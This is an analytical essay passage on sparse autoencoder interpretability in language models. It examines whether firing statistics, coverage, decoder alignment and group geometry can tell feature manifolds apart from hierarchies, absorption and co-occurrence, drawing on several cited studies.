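*SynthSAEBench* includes the complications that this benchmark leaves out. Its artificial features have correlated firing and form parent-child trees, and some siblings never fire together. A useful next test would mix such features with manifolds and count how often the Ising method reports a manifold where there is none. Reconstruction quality would not reveal these mistakes. When *SynthSAEBench* made the features more strongly correlated, its SAEs explained more of the variance but were slightly worse at identifying individual features.

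### Nine latents and five measures

On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared couplings with four simpler measures: decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation probability, PMI, and the Pearson correlation of activation strengths. They used labelled data to pick the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), then computed all five measures for every pair of the nine latents. A good measure should give high values for the 9 pairs within a manifold and low values for the 27 pairs across manifolds.

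Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most cleanly, while decoder similarity and Pearson correlation failed to show the three groups. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on which latents fire together, not on where their decoder directions point. They argue that direction is a poor guide because latents that span a manifold's subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and latents for different regions of a manifold needn't have similar directions either. The second reason clearly holds for distant regions, since opposite points on a circle centred at the origin have opposite directions.

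The result covers only nine latents and is limited evidence about the Ising model. Conditional co-activation, a ratio of two counts, did about as well as the Ising model, which takes every other latent into account. But conditional co-activation separates a group cleanly only if the group's latents often fire together. So the nine latents were not a case of clean shattering, where this probability would be zero inside the group, and the comparison doesn't test the Ising method's supposed advantage with exclusive latents.

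It also doesn't test whether firing statistics can tell the explanations apart. All three groups came from variables that Bhalla and colleagues had already identified as manifolds, so a measure can succeed by separating colours from days, which are different subjects and seldom share a token. A test of whether the measure can tell a manifold from a hierarchy would have to include a parent latent with its children, and a test of whether it can tell a manifold from co-occurrence would have to include latents for concepts that merely tend to appear together.

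The same doubt applies to the largest experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, in which they ran the method without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. The groups it found include temperature, colours and political bias, which they had independent reasons to call manifolds because they had already studied these variables with labelled prompts. The method also found a group they hadn't looked for, which they interpret as a manifold of uncertainty in scientific text, running from small to large measurement error. This group may be a manifold, but it could also arise because separate expressions for error bars, approximations and sample sizes appear together in scientific papers, and they had no prior study to rule that out. One could test this by writing sentences that differ only in their stated degree of error and seeing whether activity moves smoothly through the group.

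Goodfire itself cautions that grouping latents after training isn't the most efficient way to find manifolds. A harder problem is that some causes of joint firing aren't in the data the method uses.

### Causes that no latent represents

Bhalla and colleagues prefer couplings to correlations because correlations mix direct and indirect ties. Two latents can be correlated merely because a third latent, or a topic, influences both. By a classical theorem, the coupling $J_{ab}$ in an Ising model is zero exactly when latents $a$ and $b$ are independent given all the other latents. Using couplings would therefore remove the indirect ties, but this holds only under certain conditions.

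The theorem assumes that every firing pattern has a nonzero probability. A TopK SAE with exactly $k$ active latents breaks this assumption. If $k-1$ of the other latents are active, exactly one of $a$ and $b$ must fire, whatever they represent, so no pair is independent given the rest. Bhalla and colleagues mention the fixed number of active latents when they explain why a model for normally distributed data wouldn't fit, but it also conflicts with the theorem for the Ising model.

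The fixed budget probably has little effect on most pairs. If an SAE picked ten of its 512 latents at random for each sample, the phi coefficient of every pair would be only −0.002. The unlabelled Llama experiment uses BatchTopK, which also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. But hierarchies and tilings break the assumption even without a fixed budget. If a child never fires without its parent, or two tiles never fire together, some firing patterns are impossible in any SAE.

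Hidden causes are a more serious problem. The Ising model includes only latents, so it can't account for a cause that no latent represents. Suppose a topic covers 10% of tokens, and two latents each fire on 30% of tokens within the topic and on 1% elsewhere, independently of each other in both cases. They then fire together about six times as often as chance predicts, with a phi of 0.20. If a third latent fires exactly when the topic is present, the model attributes the association to that latent, and the coupling between the first two is zero. If no latent represents the topic, their coupling is about 0.56, and nothing in the fitted model distinguishes it from a coupling produced by a direct link.

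An SAE can easily lack such a latent, because the dictionary may be too narrow or the topic too weak on a given token to be among the top $k$. Latents whose meaning seems to change from text to text, like those that Sun and colleagues found, can't account for a topic across a whole corpus either.

Absorption also creates hidden causes, even when the parent has a latent. Suppose the parent from the start of this section has two children that each occur on 5% of inputs. Among inputs with the parent, each child is present a fifth of the time, independently of the other. The children then fire together on 1% of inputs, four times as often as chance predicts. Without absorption, the parent latent fully explains this, so the children have no coupling.

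Now suppose that both children have absorbed the parent, so that the parent latent is silent whenever either child fires. When the parent latent is silent, the parent feature may be absent or present in absorbed form, and the Ising model can't distinguish these cases. The children now have a positive coupling of about 0.39, and the parent latent has strong negative couplings to both. The method would probably still put the three latents in one group, since it ignores signs, but the signs would suggest three pieces of a manifold, two of which overlap, rather than a parent and its children.

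A hidden parent is even harder to detect if the children exclude one another, as day names do. The seven day latents have negative couplings whether they tile a circle, have absorbed a common parent, or represent seven alternatives. Partial absorption can instead look like no absorption, because the parent latent's on/off states still fit an intact hierarchy.

### Counting again on a different corpus

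If a link between latents comes from the choice of documents, it should change when the documents change. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links SAE latents that are active in the same sentences of a textbook. The resulting graph lines up with the book's chapters, even though the method doesn't use the table of contents, and within one chapter it seems to separate four subchapters on respiration. Another textbook that arranged the subject differently might give a different graph from the same SAE.

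This suggests a test that needs no new SAE. A researcher could run the language model on a second collection of text, record which latents fire, and fit the couplings again. In the topic example, the coupling of 0.56 disappears if the new collection doesn't contain the topic, because the latents then fire independently, each on 1% of tokens. It also disappears if the whole collection is on the topic, because they then fire independently, each on 30%. A topic can produce a coupling only if it is present on some tokens and absent on others, so the test also works within one corpus, by fitting the Ising model separately to each type of document. Another option is to add document type to the Ising model as an extra variable, so that the topic is no longer hidden.

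Relationships between latents that come from a hierarchy or a tiling should be more stable across texts than those that come from mere co-occurrence. An unabsorbed parent latent should fire whenever its child latent fires, in any text. Latents for neighbouring tiles that don't overlap should not fire on the same token, in any text that mentions both values.

Some statistics change even when the relation between two latents doesn't. In the first example, the child accounts for a fifth of the parent's occurrences, and phi is 0.40. In a corpus where it accounts for three-fifths, phi rises to 0.73, although the child still never occurs without the parent. Someone comparing the two phi coefficients might wrongly conclude that the relation depends on the corpus. The probability of the parent given the child avoids this mistake, because it is 1 in both corpora. Couplings should also be more reliable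 than phi, because the fields can account for much of the change in how often each latent fires.

A stable tie can still have several causes. Thunder and lightning, for example, go together in nearly all text, though neither is a kind of the other and they don't lie on a common curve. The test also would not separate an absorbed parent from a neighbouring tile, because in both cases the two latents would still exclude each other. A more specific choice of text could help with tiles that overlap slightly. If the days form a continuum, the "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" latents might both fire on times around midnight, while the "Tuesday" and "Friday" latents would not. Each text would have to name only one day, because naming two could activate both latents whether or not the days form a continuum.

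The SAE's latents also depend on the text it was trained on. In the parish newsletter example, the "Sunday" latent that absorbed the newsletter feature would still add part of the newsletter direction to every "Sunday" in a broader corpus, and the newsletter latent would still not fire on "Sunday" in real newsletters. The two latents would exclude each other as consistently as before, even though only the original documents had connected them. Researchers can use new text to detect this accidental connection only if they also measure the feature another way, such as with a probe trained on the new corpus, or train a new SAE.

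## When is one latent the parent of another?

Researchers who look for hierarchies among latents usually rely on one firing statistic. If "Monday" is a child of "day of the week", the general day latent should fire wherever the "Monday" latent does. *Tree SAE* calls this condition activation coverage and measures it as

$$\text{coverage}(p,c) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{number of tokens on which } c \text{ fires}}$$

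where $p$ is the candidate parent and $c$ the candidate child. This is the conditional firing probability $P(p \mid c)$, which was 0.90 for the general day latent and the "Monday" latent in the first section. A pair counts as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

Chanin and colleagues say that two features form a hierarchy if the parent is active every time the child is. Coverage became the measure of hierarchy because it follows this definition closely. Unlike phi, coverage also shows which latent would be the parent.

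However, coverage measures latents rather than the features that the definition describes. Full absorption reduces coverage to 0, so a search based on coverage misses hierarchies where full absorption occurs.

Masked cosine similarity (MCS) is a relative of coverage that also uses activation strengths. It is the cosine between two latents' activations, computed only on the tokens where one of them fires. With the child's tokens $X_c$ as the mask, it reads

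$$\text{MCS}(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X_c} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x \in X_c} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x \in X_c} f_c(x)^2}}$$

The original version repeats the calculation on the parent's tokens and keeps the larger value, so it doesn't show which latent is the parent. It was used to link latents from SAEs of different widths, with a threshold of about 0.4.

If every activation is either 0 or 1, the formula above reduces to the square root of coverage. The day pair then scores 0.95 in one direction and 0.42 in the other. A threshold of 0.4 would accept a parent that fires in only 16% of the cases where the child fires.

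When MCS is computed from activation strengths rather than on/off values, it doesn't depend on how strong either latent is overall, so a parent that always fires at a hundredth of the child's strength scores a perfect 1. Some versions multiply the score by the ratio of the two latents' highest activations, but those maxima come from all text and don't show how strongly the parent fires on the child's tokens. *Tree SAE* compares four versions, using either activation strengths or on/off values, each with and without this scaling. On/off values without scaling work best in its tests, and that version ranks pairs exactly as coverage does.

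### Unrelated pairs with perfect coverage

*Tree SAE* gives two main counterexamples to coverage, both from SAEs trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The first is a "PCA feature", a dense latent whose decoder direction is close to the direction in which activation vectors vary most. It fires on 20% of the test tokens, which share no evident meaning, yet it has perfect coverage of most of the rarer, interpretable latents in the comparison.

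The second is a latent that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the weekdays. It has at least three children by coverage. Two are more specific time latents, one of them for "Monday", but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero, so these weak activations count as much as a strong one on "Monday".

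These cases show that coverage can't establish a hierarchy. They are weaker evidence of how often coverage misleads in ordinary SAEs, because both come from Tree SAEs, the new architecture that the paper proposes. In a Tree SAE, every latent below the top level has an assigned parent, and the model sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. An assigned pair therefore has a coverage of 1 whatever the two latents represent.

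This gating could explain both counterexamples. Density alone can't produce perfect coverage, because a latent that fired on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of another latent's firings. But during training, a Tree SAE regularly moves children that have stopped firing to new parents, favouring those with a high total loss on the tokens where they fire. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens accumulates a lot of loss, so it should receive many children. A child assigned to the time latent can learn only from tokens on which the time latent fires, including any political words on which the time latent fires by accident.

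The paper's appendix has examples from SAEs without gating. In a Matryoshka SAE, one latent has two children with coverage of about 0.98 or more, one of which is unrelated to it, though the text and the figure caption disagree on which. In a TopK SAE, a latent has five children with similar coverage, all related to it. So coverage can pick out an unrelated latent even without gating, but these examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

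A simple rule can remove the densest false parents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) build graphs of parents and children from SAEs for image models, using a coverage threshold of 0.9. They delete any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary (just over 300 of 6,144 latents). This rule would probably remove a PCA latent, but not the time latent.

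### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* adds a second requirement, which is that both latents' decoder directions must help to reconstruct the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the two decoder directions and $d_c^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept. Nobody knows $d_c^*$ in a language model, so the researchers estimate it with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child fires from all others. Taking the minimum means that a good match for one latent can't make up for a poor match for the other.

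The child's encoder can't replace the probe, even though using it may take less compute, because it would give every parent a score near zero. The paper derives this in a simplified model. When a child fires with its parent, the child's encoder subtracts whatever the parent already supplies, which makes it nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction.

The condition rejects both counterexamples. The PCA latent aligns so poorly with the probes for the ten latents it covers best that it ranks only within the top 20,000 of about 24,000 latents. The time latent aligns well with the probes for its two time-related children but much less with the probe for the political one.

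Alignment can't replace coverage, however, because coverage is needed to show that a candidate parent is general enough. A latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", aligns better with the "Monday" probe than the time latent does, presumably because "Monday" begins with "Mon". Alignment alone would therefore make the prefix latent the parent of "Monday".

To compare architectures, the researchers drew 100 parents from the denser half of each SAE and collected their children, using either the built-in tree or MCS. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five that aligned best with the probe for the child. A substantially higher share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, even when MCS chose the pairs. Within Tree SAEs, pairs from the built-in tree passed slightly more often than pairs chosen by MCS.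 The paper shows the error rates only in charts and reports that some pairs in the built-in tree still fail.

The comparison favours Tree SAEs in one respect, because their loss trains them towards the property that the test measures. The loss makes each level of the tree reconstruct the input without the levels below it, and in a simplified model this pulls the parent's direction towards the child's concept. The test still shows that the training works, but a lower score for another SAE needn't mean that it found fewer real hierarchies.

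The evidence for coverage is better in ordinary TopK SAEs. Among the 20 best-covered children of each of 100 parents, pairs with higher coverage were also more likely to pass the probe test. Coverage is therefore informative on average, though it can't establish whether a particular pair is parent and child.

### What decoder alignment can miss

The probe is trained on the child latent's own firings, so if the "Monday" latent misses some Mondays or fires on other words, the probe will reflect those errors. The probe also depends on which tokens are used for comparison. Suppose "Monday" adds two perpendicular, equally strong directions to the activation, one for days in general and one for Monday. A probe that takes the difference between average activations would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the general direction if "Monday" were compared with ordinary text. If "Monday" were compared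 only with other days, the general direction would cancel out and the cosine would be zero. Both probes detect "Monday", but only the first gives evidence that the general day latent is the parent of the "Monday" latent.

Decoder directions can also change while firing and reconstruction stay the same, because an SAE can move part of the parent's direction between the two latents. The table gives the reconstruction score for five versions of the pair from the section on absorption. In the table, the true child concept is the sum of the parent and child directions, rescaled to length 1.

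| Share of the parent's direction in the child latent | Coverage | Child's alignment | Parent's alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0 (accurate) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 (full absorption) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first four versions fire on the same inputs and reconstruct them equally well, so a plain TopK loss is the same for all four. Their scores, however, range from 0 to 0.71. In the last row, by contrast, the directions pass but coverage fails. A pair with good alignment and no coverage could therefore be an absorbed parent and its child or, as the last section showed, two neighbouring tiles on a circle.

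A manifold can also produce false parents that pass both tests. The broad 90-degree tile from the last section fully covers the narrow 18-degree tile inside it. Their centres are at most 36 degrees apart, so the broad latent's direction has a cosine of at least 0.81 with the centre of the narrow tile. This pair scores higher than the real parent and child in the accurate row of the table.

We should expect such high scores on a manifold. Michaud and colleagues assume in their model of SAE training that all the latents for one feature have decoder directions inside that feature's subspace. If the subspace has only two or three dimensions, many of these directions must lie close together. *Tree SAE*'s top-five rule is stricter than a fixed cut-off, since a dense set of narrow latents could push the broad one out of the top five. But many similar children could push out a real parent in the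 same way.

A latent for the 1980s could easily be mistaken for the parent of a latent for 1987, because every "1987" belongs to the 1980s. The network might have a separate feature for the decade, or it might store only a position on a timeline, which the SAE covers with broad and narrow latents. The years where the broad latent starts and stops firing can help distinguish these cases. A decade feature should change between 1989 and 1990, whereas a latent covering part of a timeline could just as well run from 1983 to 1992. However, a latent that stops at a decade boundary might still be covering part of a timeline, especially if the tokenizer splits the year after the decade digit.

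### More demanding definitions of a parent

Grandien and colleagues argue that coverage is only one of several things to expect from a hierarchy. They also propose that:

- a child should be more specific than its parent
- the children of one parent should resemble one another
- the parent should usually fire at least as strongly as the child when both are active
- some child should often be active when the parent is
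- the parent's activation should rise with that of its most active child

The third requirement addresses the weak parent activity in the political example. The researchers expect it to hold on average but not on every input. For example, an image model can have higher confidence that an image contains an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, even if the egg latent is a child of the chicken latent.

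They score a latent as more specific when the images that activate it are more alike. They apply these measures to six SAE designs, mostly trained on image representations from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures.

About a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE appear in the coverage graph. Children in the graph are mostly more specific than their parents and resemble their siblings. But the parent often activates more weakly than its active child, and their activation strengths correlate poorly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, since a stronger child seems to reduce its parent's activation without bringing it to zero. It resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced in toy models.

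Their results for H-SAE, a design with an explicit hierarchy, show that building coverage into the architecture doesn't guarantee that one latent represents a kind of what the other represents. An H-SAE has 361 general latents, each with its own group of 16 specific ones, and when a general latent is selected, one latent from its group becomes active. The firing patterns look hierarchical by design, but the supposed children are almost never more specific than their parents by the researchers' measure, and some have no clear meaning.

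The best results come from a Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels, rather than dictionary sizes as in the design by Bussmann and colleagues. Only this design's graphs on CLIP go well beyond two levels, with chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The graphs also group angels with birds, probably because of their wings, and put swimming pools and billiard tables under a common "pool" latent. The pool grouping probably reflects CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for both. If so, the "pool" latent matches something in the model, even though no sensible taxonomy of objects would contain it.

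These extra requirements make accidental pairs easier to reject, but most don't exclude nested tiles. A broad tile responds to a wider range of inputs than a narrow one inside it, the narrow tiles resemble one another, and one of them is usually active when the broad tile is. The correlation requirement might reject nested tiles, because the broad latent weakens and the narrow one strengthens as a point moves from the centre of the broad tile towards the centre of a narrow one. But soft absorption would also make the correlation low, so a low correlation wouldn't distinguish it from nested tiles.

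### HiPACE and the collapse into a family direction

Zhang and colleagues examine whole families of latents instead of pairs. Their evaluation method, HiPACE, tests a theory of when an SAE replaces several child latents with one shared direction. They use "absorption" to mean this replacement, not a parent latent's failure to fire.

In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. Here $v$ is the direction that the whole family shares, $r_i$ is a perpendicular direction specific to child $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. If $k$ children are active at once, an SAE can represent them in two ways:

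1. It can use one latent per child. The reconstruction is perfect, and a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent costs $\lambda k$.
2. It can use one latent along $v$. This costs only $\lambda$ in sparsity but loses every child's specific part, for a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The single latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this phase boundary lies at 0.50 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With one active child, the single family latent never gives a lower loss. A token has only one first letter or day, so the theory predicts no collapse for those families. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, by contrast, needs only one child. The first option resembles their full absorption, because every child latent contains the family direction and no separate parent latent fires.

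On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. That check compares the two strategies directly, so it mainly confirms that the formula works when the number of active children varies. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, matched the prediction to within one active latent in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's specific parts.

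Zhang and colleagues studied a real model, Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of others. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions match the family direction than they match the children's directions. They also estimated the family's threshold $\lambda_c$. A lower threshold should favour a shared direction, so the theory predicts a negative correlation between $\lambda_c$ and the family direction's advantage in matching.

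For each layer, they chose the exact measure using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new families. The correlations below control for family size.

| Layer | First 50 families | New families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 | 41 |

A control experiment replaced the children in each family with children from other families. None of 500 random regroupings gave a correlation as strong as the real families did in either layer. The result also held up on new families. Together, these checks make it better evidence than a few well-chosen examples.

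The meaning of the correlation is less certain. The threshold estimate depends on family size and on how much the children differ, so with family size controlled, the correlation mostly shows that SAEs favour the shared direction more in families whose members are similar. The theory predicts this, but the common direction of a tight cluster may also be easier for any dictionary to match. The control also doesn't rule out co-occurrence as an explanation, because real siblings such as fruits often appear in the same recipes, while children drawn from different families rarely share a topic. A stricter control would use words that occur together without being siblings, such as "apple", "orchard" and "pie".

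HiPACE also provides little evidence about which latent is the parent. Before developing the family measure, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test based on how often a family's members share the same most active latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They traced this to family size, since a single latent is more likely to be the most active by chance in a small family. They later added family directions to the model's activations, and the parent direction and the child directions changed the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.052. They conclude that the effect comes from the family's subspace and not from one parent latent. A subspace could equally contain a manifold, so HiPACE supports the existence of families without showing that they are hierarchies.

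### Testing where the parent is silent

All of these methods look mainly at inputs on which the candidate parent fires. Another approach, the gap test, would look at inputs on which it should fire but doesn't. It is a proposal, not an established method, and it would have four steps:

1. Decide independently where the parent feature is present, using labels or a probe.
2. List the inputs on which the feature is present but the candidate parent latent is silent or unusually weak.
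3. Find which latents fire on those inputs instead.
4. Check whether the gaps follow particular child concepts, one unbroken stretch of a variable, or certain kinds of text.

The first step matters because a latent that fires from Monday to Friday may correctly represent "working day", in which case it has no gap.

An example from Chanin and colleagues shows how the last step could help. A latent seems to represent US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, which each have their own latents. If the general latent covered a region of a map, the missing cities should form a region too. A compact region containing New York and Detroit would probably include Cleveland, so if the latent fires on Cleveland, absorption is the better explanation.

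| Where the candidate parent is silent | Explanation it favours | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| On scattered values that have their own latents | Absorption | A manifold that folds, so that distant values lie close together |
| On one unbroken stretch | Tiling | Absorption by children that happen to be neighbours |
| On the same value in some kinds of text but not others | Separate features that occur together | A child concept specific to those texts |

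The test is informative only when the latent has several gaps. If a general day latent is silent only on Sunday, the gap is an unbroken stretch whatever caused it. Two missing days chosen at random would be neighbours a third of the time, but four missing months chosen at random would form an unbroken run only about 2% of the time. Hours of the week would work better still, because a tile might stop in the middle of a day, whereas a child latent such as "Sunday" should cover the whole day.

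Random gaps are also too simple a comparison, because an SAE is more likely to have separate latents for common values, and common values can be neighbours. Small numbers are more frequent than large ones, for example, so absorption could remove an unbroken run from the low end of a general number latent. Clarke and colleagues found a number cluster that covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". This could come from absorption or from a tile that ends at "two".

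How strongly the latent fires near a gap could help with such cases. Under absorption, a general day latent should fire at its usual strength on Saturday and Monday and stop only on Sunday. Under tiling, it should usually weaken towards the edge of its range. This test works less well for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which can cut off an activation while it is still strong.

The absorption metric by Chanin and colleagues is the published method closest to the gap test. It covers the first three steps but not the fourth, which is unnecessary for first letters because they have no continuum between them.

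*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench uses the variant without ablation. According to *AbsTopK*, a replacement latent counts if its cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025 and it supplies at least 40% of the projection. If the days lie on an off-centre circle, the latent for a neighbouring tile could meet both conditions, and this variant would then detect absorption even though the SAE had only tiled the circle.

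Some definitions of absorption don't separate the two cases either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats concepts as sets of inputs, with the child's set inside the parent's. Absorption occurs if the parent latent doesn't fire on some non-negligible part of the child's set. Under this definition, a broad latent whose range ends halfway through Sunday counts as absorbed, whatever caused the gap.

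No published study seems to have applied all four steps to a variable that could be either a hierarchy or a continuum. Months would be a practical first case because they have a known order, clear labels and enough values that a run of gaps would be unlikely to occur by chance.

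## Does a group's geometry show a continuum or a set of categories?

An absorbed parent and its child can have the same firing counts and the same angle between their decoder directions as two neighbouring tiles of a manifold. A group of latents carries more information than a pair. Its decoder directions may span as many dimensions as there are latents, or they may all lie in a plane.

### A family and a circle on paper

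Suppose a parent feature and its seven children have perpendicular directions of equal strength, and every child's latent has absorbed the parent. Each child latent then points along the sum of the parent's direction and the child's own. The table compares this family with eight latents spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin.

| | Absorbed family | Tiled circle |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Seven children and their parent | Eight tiles |
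| Cosines between decoder directions | 0.5 between any two children, 0.71 between the parent and each child | 0.71 for neighbours, then 0, −0.71, and −1 for opposite tiles |
| Dimensions spanned (rank) | 8 | 2 |

The children are all equally similar to one another, but tiles are less similar the farther apart they are on the circle. Each latent in the family also adds a dimension, while the tiles span only two dimensions, however many there are.

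Both differences would be less clear in real data. The parent latent lies only about 21 degrees outside the space its children span, so noise could easily hide the eighth dimension. The circle may also not be centred on the origin. If seven tiles cover a circle of radius 1 whose plane lies at a distance of 1 from the origin, the cosines are 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05 for days that are one, two and three steps apart. They average 0.42, close to the family's 0.5, so the average similarity within a group is a poor way to tell the two structures apart. The cosines still clearly fall as the days get further apart, though, and the seven tiles span only three dimensions.

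Research on categories supports the geometry this comparison assigns to a family. Park and colleagues (2024) studied how language models represent concepts with several members. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), they found that such a concept corresponds to the solid shape whose corners are its members' vectors, and that this shape is typically a simplex. A simplex is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and a six-dimensional shape for seven. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) relates this work to an older finding that the final layer of a classification network tends to place the classes at the corners of a simplex. It adds that in Park and colleagues' account, hierarchy appears as orthogonality, which fits the perpendicular directions assumed here.

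However, a simplex is easy to get. Any seven points form one unless they happen to fit into fewer than six dimensions, and an activation space with 4,096 dimensions leaves plenty of room. A simplex rules out a flat ring, but a curve that twists through enough dimensions can pass through its corners. Take the smooth closed curve

$$x(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta)$$

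and place seven tiles on it at equal intervals. Every pair of tiles then has a cosine of −1/6, so the tiles sit at the corners of a perfectly regular simplex. If the curve's centre lies about 1.15 from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the curve, every cosine is exactly 0.5. The seven tiles then have the same angles and the same rank as seven children that have absorbed a parent. The curve would show only if there were more tiles, because close neighbours on it do point in similar directions.

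The comparison also fails the other way, because separate categories can lie in few dimensions. A network could store seven unrelated states at the corners of a flat heptagon, and their directions would match those of seven tiles on a circle. This is plausible for days of the week, because texts mention neighbouring days in similar contexts, and such correlations in the training data can produce a ring by themselves. Low rank is therefore evidence of a shared plane, but we still have to find out what lies between the points.

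### Two tests for an irreducible feature

Engels and colleagues look for multidimensional features without deciding in advance what they represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes the procedure:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions are similar.
2. Take every activation vector on which at least one latent in the group fires, and decode it with that group alone.
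3. Run a principal component analysis (PCA) on the results, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and score the planes that these directions define.

They divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. For the 65,536 latents of their Mistral 7B SAE, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected component as a cluster.

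The first step favours some explanations. It can keep an absorbed family together because each child has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. If no child had absorbed the parent, the eight latents would be perpendicular and nothing would link them. Tiles stay together as long as neighbours point in similar directions, even if opposite tiles have a cosine of −1.

To score the clusters, Engels and colleagues define what it means for a feature $f$ to be reducible. Some rotation must split it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or the feature may be a mixture, in which some of the inputs lie in a slice with fewer dimensions. Their example is "breed of dog", with one axis per breed and only one breed active at a time. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure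 how close a feature comes:

$$\text{Sep}(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

$$\text{Mix}_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index, $\text{Sep}$, is the mutual information between the two parts, which is the number of bits one part provides about the other. Engels and colleagues compute it at 1,000 angles in each plane and keep the lowest value. A high value rules out two independent features that merely occur together. It doesn't rule out correlated features, which are common within a topic, or categories, because mutually exclusive alternatives are strongly dependent. For seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, the index is about 1.95 bits, even if the network treats them as unrelated.

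The mixture index, $\text{Mix}$, is the largest share of inputs that fits in one thin band, where $v$ and $c$ set the band's direction and position. Gradient descent finds the band, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. The table gives $\text{Mix}$ for three idealised groups.

| Arrangement | Mixture index |
|---|---|
| Seven categories at the corners of a six-dimensional simplex | 86% |
| Seven categories at the corners of a heptagon | 29% |
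| Values spread evenly around a circle | 22% |

A low value rules out the simplex, because a flat slice through six of its seven corners contains six of the seven categories. It also rules out a family in which any given child is absent from most inputs. But the value differs only slightly between the heptagon and the circle, and a little noise could hide the difference.

Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 clusters in GPT-2 Small and picked out by eye three that form circles, one each for days, months and years of the twentieth century. When they ranked 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the indices differently moved months down to 105th, with days at 8th and years at 12th. In Mistral 7B, they looked through roughly 2,000 clusters and again found days and months, but no other obviously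 irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

The next experiment tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a clear circle doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

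For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe that maps activations to a circle. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and it carried over better to neighbouring layers. At layer 6, it shifted the preference between the two answers by about as much as at layer 8, while the directly fitted plane had almost no effect.

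These experiments show that the plane holds enough information about the day to determine the answer. They don't show that the representation of the day is continuous, because each intervention writes one of seven positions. Engels and colleagues also tried points throughout the plane and found that the model's top answer depends mainly on the angle. But the top answer is always a single day, so the map would show seven sectors whether the representation is continuous or categorical.

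### Four ways of looking at a group

The shape that a researcher sees also depends on what they plot. Engels and colleagues plot reconstructions from a group's latents, which show the network's activity only after the SAE has divided it up. Bhalla and colleagues compare this with three other views, using the top three latents for days and the top three for colours:

- **Original activations:** run PCA on the activation vectors themselves, which serves as the reference.
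- **Decoder subspace:** project the activation vectors onto the space that the group's decoder directions span, then run PCA.
- **Partial reconstruction:** decode with the group alone, then run PCA.
- **Latent activations:** use each latent's activation as a coordinate.

Projection onto the decoder subspace reproduced the continuous shape most faithfully, probably because it uses the latents only to choose the subspace and does not depend on when they fire. If seven latents tile a circle and fire one at a time, the third and fourth views both make the continuum look like seven categories. The third turns the circle into seven spokes, one along each decoder direction, and the fourth puts each tile on its own axis, as the spectral-gap check does.

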